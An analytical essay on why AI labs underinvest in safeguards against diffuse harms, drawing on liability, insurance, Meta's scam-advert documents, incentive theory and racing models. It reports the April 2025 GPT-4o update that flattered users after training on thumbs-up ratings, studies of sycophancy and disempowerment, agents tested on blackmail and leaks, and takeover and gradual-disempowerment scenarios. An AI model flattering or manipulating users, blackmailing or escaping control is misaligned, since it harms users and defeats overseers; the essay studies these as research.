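However, the timing can't show that the suit was the reason. News coverage was intense, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California was passing a law on them. These also threatened the company with costs, so the model could still hold even if the suit had little effect. But OpenAI was interested in the subject before the Raine family sued. It had published research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional use of ChatGPT in March 2025.

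Internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, come close to showing a company's own calculation, which neither of these cases does. Reuters reported on them in November 2025. Late in 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. One document put its revenue from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems calculated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices.

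Meta's spokesman said that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included too much. The company also planned to reduce the share over the following years. But if the figures are even roughly right, removing the riskiest adverts would have cost Meta about $7 billion a year in revenue and saved it from a much smaller bill. Such lost revenue belongs in *x*, along with the wages of safety staff.

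These scams could be traced, since a scam has a victim, a date and usually a payment record, and Meta knew which adverts looked suspicious. Meta's share of the cost was low mainly because penalties were small compared with its revenue and US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. These documents mainly concern Meta's advertising business, so they are only indirect evidence about AI labs, but they show that a company can measure a harm, know roughly how to reduce it and still find that the penalties are too small to justify the cost of doing so.

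### What customers make a developer pay

Customers can make a developer pay without going to court. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses or legal costs with no upper limit. When a developer gives one to a business client, it can end up paying the full cost of a harm that first cost the client money.

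Clients do not always push for more safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects a severe incident to damage customers' trust. But the company also warns that delaying or restricting a model for further tests could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships.

Tsoy's model helps show how much clients' concern for safety influences the developer. In it, one AI provider sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The businesses bear the cost of accidents through fines and damaged reputations, while the provider is assumed not to be liable. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over the access fee. The businesses then add their own safety training and compete for customers.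 The provider still gains something from safety because the businesses will pay a higher fee for safer AI.

The provider may underinvest because it receives only part of this extra value. Suppose it has half of the bargaining power and charges by subscription, and its safety data carry over only partly to the businesses' own tasks (an exponent of ½ in the model). As long as the businesses also invest, the provider chooses about a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's total profit. The businesses would gain collectively by paying for more of it, but they bargain separately.

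The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. A safer chatbot lowers a travel agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals, but the agency does not bear the rivals' losses. Under Tsoy's formulas with β = 1, two businesses with moderately similar products aim for about 15% more safety than the level that maximises industry profit. Ten businesses selling close substitutes aim for about 2.6 times that level.

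This is excessive only in terms of profit. Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model leaves out catastrophes and any costs that don't reach the businesses. A travel agency will hear about it if its chatbot gives a customer wrong advice on cancelling a booking. If the chatbot makes thousands of customers slightly more credulous, nobody complains, and the agency has no reason to pay for a better AI model. Loss of skill is an intermediate case. An employer suffers when its staff get worse at their work, but some of them will have changed jobs before the loss becomes obvious, and their next employers will bear it.

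Anthropic's prospectus is a useful guide to which harms the company thinks could cost it money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he had assembled in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. The prospectus lists catastrophe, job losses, rogue agents and concentration of power as possible costs to Anthropic. It even lists the company's candour about danger, since plaintiffs might use its statements against it in court. It mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention loss of skill. This omission suggests that Anthropic doesn't expect loss of skill to cost it much. It doesn't prove that the company ignores the problem, because the purpose of these warnings is to tell investors about risks to their money.

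### What insurers will cover

Insurance could turn a distant or uncertain harm into a yearly cost. If insurers charge careful companies less, a developer has a reason to add safeguards before anyone sues. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that companies adopt better practices to lower their premiums, and that these practices can then become industry standards. The specialist AI insurer Armilla already requires continuing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* found initial signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, although standard approaches will take time.

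Other insurers are withdrawing cover for generative AI. Standard clauses that exclude it from general liability policies became available to US insurers in January 2026. By August, 2,369 records of such exclusions were in force and no state-approved product replaced the lost cover, according to Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

The most detailed study of the AI insurance market, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), checked 55 AI threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of these. In slightly more than half of those, the insurer said it covered the threat, while 27.5% were ambiguous and 19.7% were exclusions. The paper treats the share covered as an upper limit because it relies on public material, such as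 product pages, and an insurer that advertises cover for a threat may still refuse a particular claim.

Several products cover false statements by a model, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, bias and a model's gradual loss of accuracy. These mostly harm an identifiable customer or third party, who can put a figure on the loss. The list of threats comes largely from computer security, and none of its eight groups covers loss of skill, emotional dependence or the quality of public information.

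Insurers have reason to avoid such harms. Leung and colleagues list conditions that make a risk insurable, among them that losses happen by chance, that someone can estimate their probability and size, and that they do not all happen at once. Loss of skill is more a steady process than an accident, and nobody can yet estimate its cost. An insurer also has no reason to charge for a harm that never leads to a claim. Insurance passes on the costs of legal liability, so it can do little about a harm for which nobody is liable.

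Very large losses are a different problem for insurers, because many businesses may rely on one model and all claim at the same time if it fails. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across many policyholders. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer" may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident, and that "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

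Existing insurance cover is small even compared with the cost of ordinary lawsuits. Leung and colleagues list specialist policies with limits of $25 million and $50 million. OpenAI may have had up to $300 million of cover, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Semafor. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the books settlement, and Anthropic had to pay part of it from its own funds.

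A rich company without insurance still has reason to be careful because it pays the whole bill itself, whereas an insured one may take less care if the insurer can't observe what it does. A lack of insurance matters more for small developers, which have few assets to lose and would benefit most from an insurer that checked their work.

### Do AI's benefits cancel the problem?

AI companies are also not paid for many of the benefits they create. A cheap medical assistant may help patients who would have paid far more for it, and a discovery made with AI may help people who never use the product. One could argue that if companies had to pay for every harm but collected only part of the benefit, society would have too little AI. On this view, letting companies pay little for diffuse harms roughly compensates them for the benefits they are not paid for.

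The argument has some force when a company is deciding whether to offer a product at all, because outsiders would lose the benefits of a useful product if full liability drove it off the market. But the formula concerns how safe to make a product the company will sell anyway. If the benefits to outsiders don't depend on what the company spends on safeguards, they don't affect the best level of spending.

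The objection is stronger when safeguards reduce those benefits, for example by delaying a release or making a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose each dollar the company spends on safeguards also destroys *e* dollars of benefit to outsiders. The best level of spending for society is then √(*h*/(1 + *e*)) − 1. With *h* = 100 and *e* = 1, it falls from $9 million to about $6 million. The company in the example would then be spending too much on the traced harm ($8 million) and still far too little on the diffuse one ($1 million). For $1 million to be the right amount, each dollar of safeguards would have to destroy $24 of benefit to outsiders.

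A long delay to a very useful model might reach that figure. A study that follows users' skills over time, or a setting that encourages students to try a problem before they see the answer, is much less likely to. Compensating companies by not charging them for harm also rewards the wrong companies, because the size of this hidden subsidy depends on how much untraceable damage a product does, not on how much good it does.

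## Why do labs fund some safety work that nobody bills them for?

Frontier labs test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and they study how a future model might escape human control. Nobody has sued a lab over either risk. Part of this spending fits the cost argument, because a catastrophe could destroy most of a lab's value even if its victims collected little in damages. But labs started this work long before they had much to lose. OpenAI already had a safety team in 2017, when it was a non-profit with nothing to sell.

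### Safety work that improves the product

That year, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They wanted to convey goals that nobody knew how to write as a formula. By 2022 the method was making language models far more useful. OpenAI reported that year that people preferred answers from a small model trained on human feedback to answers from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

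Safety work of this kind partly pays for itself. Suppose, in the earlier formula, that each dollar spent on safeguards brings back *b* dollars in extra revenue. The company's best spending becomes

*x* = √(*s* × *h*/(1 − *b*)) − 1.

For the diffuse harm in the earlier example, where *s* × *h* was 4, the company spends $1 million if the safeguard brings in no revenue and $3 million if each dollar spent on it brings in 75 cents. If each dollar spent loses a dollar of revenue (*b* = −1), spending falls to about $0.4 million. A company that expects no bill for the harm spends nothing unless the safeguard earns back its full cost.

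In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety and ability improve together. They derived a single measure of general ability from the results of 26 chat models on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This measure accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then compared each model's rank on the measure with its rank on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

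| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

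Pairs of ordinary ability tests correlated at 0.68 on average, so a good result on any of the top three safety tests mostly means that a model is capable. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such ordinary progress as progress on safety. Labs may therefore fund some of the alignment research they publish because it is product development.

These correlations don't prove that safety work improves products, since larger models may do better at most things. The 2022 result on human feedback is better evidence that it does. The bottom of the table is more relevant to diffuse harms. It shows that more capable models flattered users more, so a lab that only improved capability would have made this problem worse.

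Later research on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, found a similar split. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more were better at completing retail customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when they extended the comparison to 40 models, so more capable models were not clearly safer or more dangerous.

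Joint benefit is a good explanation of why labs train models to follow instructions, but a poor one of why they pay experts to test whether models can help make bioweapons, or train models to refuse requests from paying customers.

### Rewarding what can be measured

Labs may also favour safety work whose results they can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard economic analysis of this problem, models an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is teaching. Exams can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and critics of performance pay fear that teachers paid by exam results will neglect what the exams leave out.

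Let *t*₁ be the teacher's effort on the measured task and *t*₂ the effort on the unmeasured one. The school gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the teacher bears a personal cost of *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The school sees only *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*. The teacher puts more effort into the measured task until the cost of a little more equals the bonus. The best bonus for the two of them together is

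*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value of a little more effort on each task, and the *C* terms with double subscripts measure how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on that task or the other. The denominator accounts for risk, so the bonus should be smaller if the measure is noisy (a large *σ*²) and the teacher dislikes an uncertain income (a large *r*).

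The upper half deals with neglect. *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of effort that leaves the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. Suppose an extra hour on either task is worth $10, and each extra hour of exam preparation takes 0.8 hours from everything else. Even with a perfectly accurate exam, the best bonus is 10 − 10 × 0.8 = $2 an hour, not $10. If the unmeasured work is worth $15 an hour, the best bonus is −$2, so the school should discourage exam preparation. (These figures are invented.)

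The formula assumes the teacher does some unmeasured work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a worker who will happily work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between tasks. Any bonus then draws all the worker's effort to the measured task. If the result is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract has a fixed wage and no bonus, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They suggest this is why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing remodelling on time. A builder offered one would hurry and skimp on advice and attention to detail.

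### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI met this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a change to reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the developer scores them with several signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

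Training scores influence a model much as the bonus influences the teacher. An answer often cannot both please users and tell them that they are wrong. Users could show their approval within seconds, but it would have taken months to learn whether the conversations had left them better informed or more dependent, and OpenAI had no score for that.

OpenAI's managers then faced a similar choice. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process. Nobody had quantified the testers' concern, and the managers launched the update.

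OpenAI completed the release on April 25. It changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day, without a court order or a fine. This is some evidence against a purely legal version of the cost argument. But the flattery was so blatant that users and journalists complained at once, and a company has commercial reasons to listen to them.

Users may not complain about milder flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. The flattered group thought themselves about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues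 also tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce the flattery. However, the experiment measured what people intended after one conversation, and some might tire of constant praise.

OpenAI's first remedy, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was a promise to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with flattery that people come to regret, but may not help with dependence, because someone who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years. OpenAI later promised to block a launch if its staff judged the model's behaviour to be bad, even when tests on users looked good. That is closer to the advice of Holmstrom and Milgrom, who argue that when an employer can't measure an important task, it can restrict competing activities instead of offering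 a bonus.

The problem may grow as AI systems do more work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the cost of automating tasks to fall much faster than the cost of checking the results. Companies would then have reason to use systems whose output meets every measured target but isn't what people wanted.

### A catastrophe can be tested for

Catastrophic risks are also easier to test for, which favours work on them. A lab can decide in advance which result on a bioweapons test would stop a launch, but there is no clear point at which a person becomes dependent on a chatbot or a profession loses its skills.

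OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update supports this explanation. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also checked its most advanced models for severe risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. OpenAI said it tested extensively for these known risks but relied partly on real-world use to reveal subtler problems, such as a change of tone. Some users therefore experienced the diffuse harm before anyone at the company had measured it.

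A test that is easy to run may still measure danger poorly. Wang and colleagues examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe records of AI agents' actions from unsafe ones. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. They also compared 18 models on three agent-safety tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the best at not completing harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, so a developer who relied on one score could easily pick the wrong model.

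Diffuse harms can become testable too, if someone pays to define them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists several recent tests of sycophancy. One measures how soon a model changes its position when a user keeps pressing, and another measures how far it validates the image users want to have of themselves. If OpenAI had used tests like these in April 2025, its managers would have had numbers on both sides of the decision.

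### Beliefs, staff and legal form

Many people who founded or joined the leading labs already thought AI might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety research. A lab that gives such people time to work on the problem can recruit and keep them more easily, so staff can put pressure on a lab that neglects it. They are likely to press hardest about the dangers that brought them into the field, which seldom included loss of skill.

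Belief in the importance of safety work has not always protected its funding. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling AI much more capable than people. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products.

Legal form, such as Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, seems to matter less. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework while a non-profit still controlled the company. Five months later, Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary company, added harmful manipulation to its own framework. If a charitable charter were decisive, we would expect the reverse, though two companies are too few to settle the matter.

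Of these explanations, only belief explains well why labs began safety research before they had products to improve or launches to approve. Joint benefit and ease of testing better explain which research survived once the labs became businesses. A lab worried about extinction still had to choose its projects. Training models to follow instructions earned money, and managers could get a clear answer from tests for dangerous abilities.

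### What labs have learned about diffuse harms

Labs do spend something on diffuse harms. OpenAI, for example, worked with the MIT Media Lab on the largest study of emotional reliance, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, surveyed over 4,000 users and followed 981 people in a 28-day randomised trial. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, and a small group accounted for much of the emotional content. The heaviest users showed more signs of dependence and socialised less, but this is only a correlation, and lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more.

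The research eventually affected the product. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests, using a detailed definition of unhealthy reliance that drew on its earlier research. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an update to GPT-5 led to about 80% fewer replies that broke the company's rules on reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50% to 97%.

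These figures describe the model's replies rather than its users, and a chatbot that recommends seeing friends in every conversation can still take up someone's evenings. Even the clinicians who graded replies on mental health, suicide and reliance agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The lab may also have applied the method from this research only because of the flattery episode and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death.

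Anthropic has studied the loss of autonomy among users of its chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used the company's privacy-preserving tool Clio to analyse 1.5 million conversations, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Some users let Claude write their messages to partners over dozens of exchanges, and a few later wrote that they regretted sending them.

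Sharma and colleagues found the same problem with user ratings that OpenAI had found. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more thumbs-up ratings than average. A scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. Users may be judging badly, or they may want someone else to decide for them. Either way, a lab that trains on these ratings without correcting for this could make its models more disempowering.

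Changes in Claude are harder to trace to this study than changes in ChatGPT are to OpenAI's. Anthropic has separately described measures to reduce sycophancy and handle conversations about self-harm. The study also mostly leaves out loss of skill, one of the clearest diffuse harms. By its definition, people who forget how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS are not disempowered, since they can still see the world accurately and act on their values. That definition is reasonable for a study of autonomy.

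### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics argue that labs, funders and governments neglect present harms partly because they spend so much effort on imagined disasters. Müller and Spielkamp make this argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit. They accept that long-term risks matter but criticise longtermism, which they describe as the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by all the people who might ever live, outweighs any harm to people alive today. They object that such probabilities are experts' guesses about something that has never happened, and that the calculation leaves no room for rights that nobody may trade away.

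They also suspect a commercial motive, because research on superintelligence lets a company look responsible without threatening its current business, while research on emotional manipulation might lead to restrictions on a profitable product. To show where the money goes, they cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment.

One reply is that the case for preventing catastrophe doesn't depend on future generations. An engineered pandemic would kill people alive today, so someone who cared only about them could still prioritise preventing it. Another reply is that the two causes may not draw on a fixed budget. Open Philanthropy's figure shows what it gave to alignment but not what it would have funded otherwise, and a donor who lost interest in preventing extinction might fund malaria prevention instead.

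*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This weakens the claim that talk of extinction distracts the public, but it provides little evidence about a lab, where a few hundred specialists have limited time and each launch has a deadline.

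The GPT-4o episode partly supports the critics, because OpenAI's tests for severe misuse could block a launch but its research on emotional reliance could not. However, managers overruled their testers and launched the flattering update because users liked it, not because they were busy with bioweapons. In this case, at least, commercial success competed with attention to a diffuse harm.

### When slow harms add up

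The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that catastrophes and slow harms can be the same thing, though both sides of this dispute tend to treat them as separate. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. Manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust could each be tolerable alone but have this effect together.

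*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the argument, AI systems outcompete people for roles in the economy, culture and other institutions. Those institutions have partly served human interests because they needed human participation. As the institutions need people less, people lose the means to steer them, even if no AI system rebels. Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working without it but let the AI's values shape what they produce.

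Müller and Spielkamp, who are critical of longtermism, describe a similar chain of events. Human rights violations could erode democracy, making it harder for societies to cooperate and leaving them unable to deal with existential threats. They think this is about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, and that it gets less attention because it is harder to model.

These arguments are weakened by the fact that slow harm gives people time to notice and respond, as they eventually did with smog and tobacco, and that each step in the chain might fail. But people can correct a harm only if they notice it. Sharma and colleagues identified users who had acted on delusions that Claude had encouraged, and most of them went on believing the delusions.

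If the arguments are right, a lab could do excellent work on sudden catastrophes and still miss a gradual one. Two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the study of Claude users, so fear of a long-run catastrophe has led at least some researchers to study a diffuse harm. A lab would have few other reasons to study such harms. Preventing a slow loss of human influence might not make a chatbot more popular, and no test in the weeks before a launch could detect such a loss.

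## When is safety work a public good, and does competition shrink it?

If a lab found a way to detect a slow loss of human influence, its rivals and everyone else could use that knowledge for free. Economic theory predicts that companies will do too little work of this kind, even when all of them would benefit from it. Competition may make the shortage worse, although economists have studied this effect mainly for catastrophes.

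### Who gets the benefit?

Some safety work mostly benefits the company that pays for it. A filter that stops a chatbot from reproducing copyrighted books protects its developer from lawsuits and does nothing for a rival's chatbot. But a published method for testing models helps every lab that reads about it, and one lab's use doesn't make it less useful to others. Its developer could keep the method secret or sell licences, but then fewer labs would use it. Society's ability to check what AI produces is even harder to sell. It depends on editors, auditors, teachers and ordinary readers who can spot mistakes, and people benefit from the corrections whether or not they helped make them.

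Suppose a testing method would cost $10 million to develop. It would save each of five labs $4 million in accidents and lawsuits, and spare the public $60 million of harm. A lab that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so none does, and each would rather let another lab pay and collect its $4 million for free. If all five shared the cost, each would pay $2 million and save $4 million. The public's $60 million affects neither decision. That does no damage here, because the labs' own savings justify a joint project. But if the method cost $30 million, the labs would turn it down even as a group, although it would be worth $80 million to everyone together. (These figures are invented.)

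The economist Paul Samuelson set out the condition for the right amount of a public good in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). Two people cannot eat the same loaf, so a baker should bake another one if a single buyer values it at more than it costs. Everyone can use the same testing method, so its developers should go on improving it until the benefits of a further improvement to all its users, added together, equal its cost:

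*MB*₁ + *MB*₂ + … + *MB*ₙ = *MC*.

Each *MB* is the value one person or company gets from a little more of the good, and *MC* is the cost of providing that extra amount.

If the labs can choose how much to spend, the best amount depends on whose savings are counted. Under the earlier formula, spending $*x* million cuts a harm of $100 million to $100/(1 + *x*) million. As in the example, each lab bears 5% of the harm and the public bears 75%.

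| Whose savings count | Share of the harm | Best spending | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lab's | 5% | $1.2m | $45m |
| All five labs' | 25% | $4m | $20m |
| The labs' and the public's | 100% | $9m | $10m |

If the labs decide separately, total spending stays at $1.2 million. Once one lab has spent that much, a further dollar would save each of the others less than a dollar, so they add nothing.

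Safety work can be worth trillions of dollars to the public. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. Samuelson saw that such sums are hard to collect, because people who expect to pay according to how much they benefit have reason to understate the benefit.

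The public is also unlikely to organise and pay for the testing method. Spread over 300 million people, $60 million is 20 cents each. Few people would spend an evening writing to a legislator for 20 cents, especially when one letter changes little and neighbours who don't write would benefit just as much. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this is why many people who each lose a little organise less well than a few who each lose a lot. The five labs have $4 million each at stake, can easily meet, and will notice if one of them hasn't paid. If one lab were large enough to save $12 million, it would pay for the whole method alone, and the smaller labs would use it for free.

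Olson added that large groups can organise if someone gains privately from organising them. Class actions work this way for billable harms, because the lawyers who combine the claims take a share of the proceeds, but nobody earns a fee for organising people whose skills have faded. Still, millions of people support environmental groups without any such reward, so small stakes make organising harder but not impossible.

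### Racing for the lead

A lab may want the whole industry to do more safety work and still cut its own, because rivals can overtake a lab that is being careful. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They expected labs to cooperate more easily if they trusted one another, if all gained a lot from caution and lost a lot from recklessness, and if no lab could gain much by cheating or lose much when others cheated. They counted unemployment and threats to political institutions, which are diffuse harms, among the risks of AI. They also noted that being first may be worth little, because latecomers can learn from the leader's research. That would give labs less reason to race.

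*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but takes time. When more firms share the industry's resources, they put more of the total into speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

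Gan puts numbers on a similar race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models *N* labs during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research. But a lab that slows down alone removes only its own share of the industry's danger, and it bears the whole cost of its delay. Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay by every lab would reduce the total danger. A racing lab accepts the month only if

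*V* ≥ *N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and *π* is that prize's share of the labs' total potential gain. Gan uses three labs, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, which gives 8.3%. A rule that slowed all the labs equally would leave their odds unchanged, so they would jointly accept a month's delay if *V* were only 0.25%. If *V* were 5%, all the labs would gain from slowing down together, but none would slow down alone.

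In Gan's main scenario, the racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint profits extends it to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If only one lab kept to the rule's pace, the others would reduce the share of computing power they use for capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

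These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that the labs would race at that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the incentive to win must be to explain such a race, but it doesn't show that labs are in one. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25%, competition for the prize explains less than half of the extra risk from racing.

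*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between launching a product that may be unsafe and waiting to test it. Launching also reveals whether the product is safe. Suppose a safe product earns $100 million in each of two periods, an unsafe one costs its maker $100 million in damages, and each has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A perfect test takes the whole first period. Launching untested loses $10 million on average in that period, so the firms would do best jointly by testing first.

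But suppose a firm that launches early with a safe product keeps 90% of the market when its rival arrives. If the two products are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.5 in their safety), this advantage is worth about $13 million, and each firm launches without testing whatever the other does. Each ends up $5 million worse off than if both had waited to test. If the early firm kept only 60% of the market, the advantage would be worth about $3 million and both would test. The numbers are invented, but the formulas are those of Choi and colleagues. Adjusting liability so that the two firms' joint interests match society's would not alone prevent this race, because each firm would still want to get ahead of the other.

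Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem, that firms may launch less than would be best for them jointly. If tests are poor and the products are very similar, each firm prefers to let the other launch and reveal whether the technology is safe. That information is then a public good, like the testing method.

### Can shared danger restrain competitors?

Economists disagree about what firms do when a catastrophe would ruin them all. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that firms race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. The paper assumes that whoever reaches AGI first gains decisive power over everyone else, so a competitor that holds back faces both the catastrophe and defeat.

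Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that restraint is possible without government intervention. In their model, two profit-seeking firms can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety catches up, because it has a lot to lose and its rival has the same reason to stop. For risks in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, because a firm that secretly continues can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

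The disagreement is largely about whether a competitor can survive coming second and whether rivals can see each other stop. Neither is easy to establish. Frontier labs keep unreleased models, which favours the more pessimistic view, but so far they have survived falling behind one another.

The models also differ on whether more firms mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do. So does Gan, who calculates a 53% chance of catastrophe with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. In the model of Choi and colleagues, however, a second firm can make the first more cautious, because each can learn from the other.

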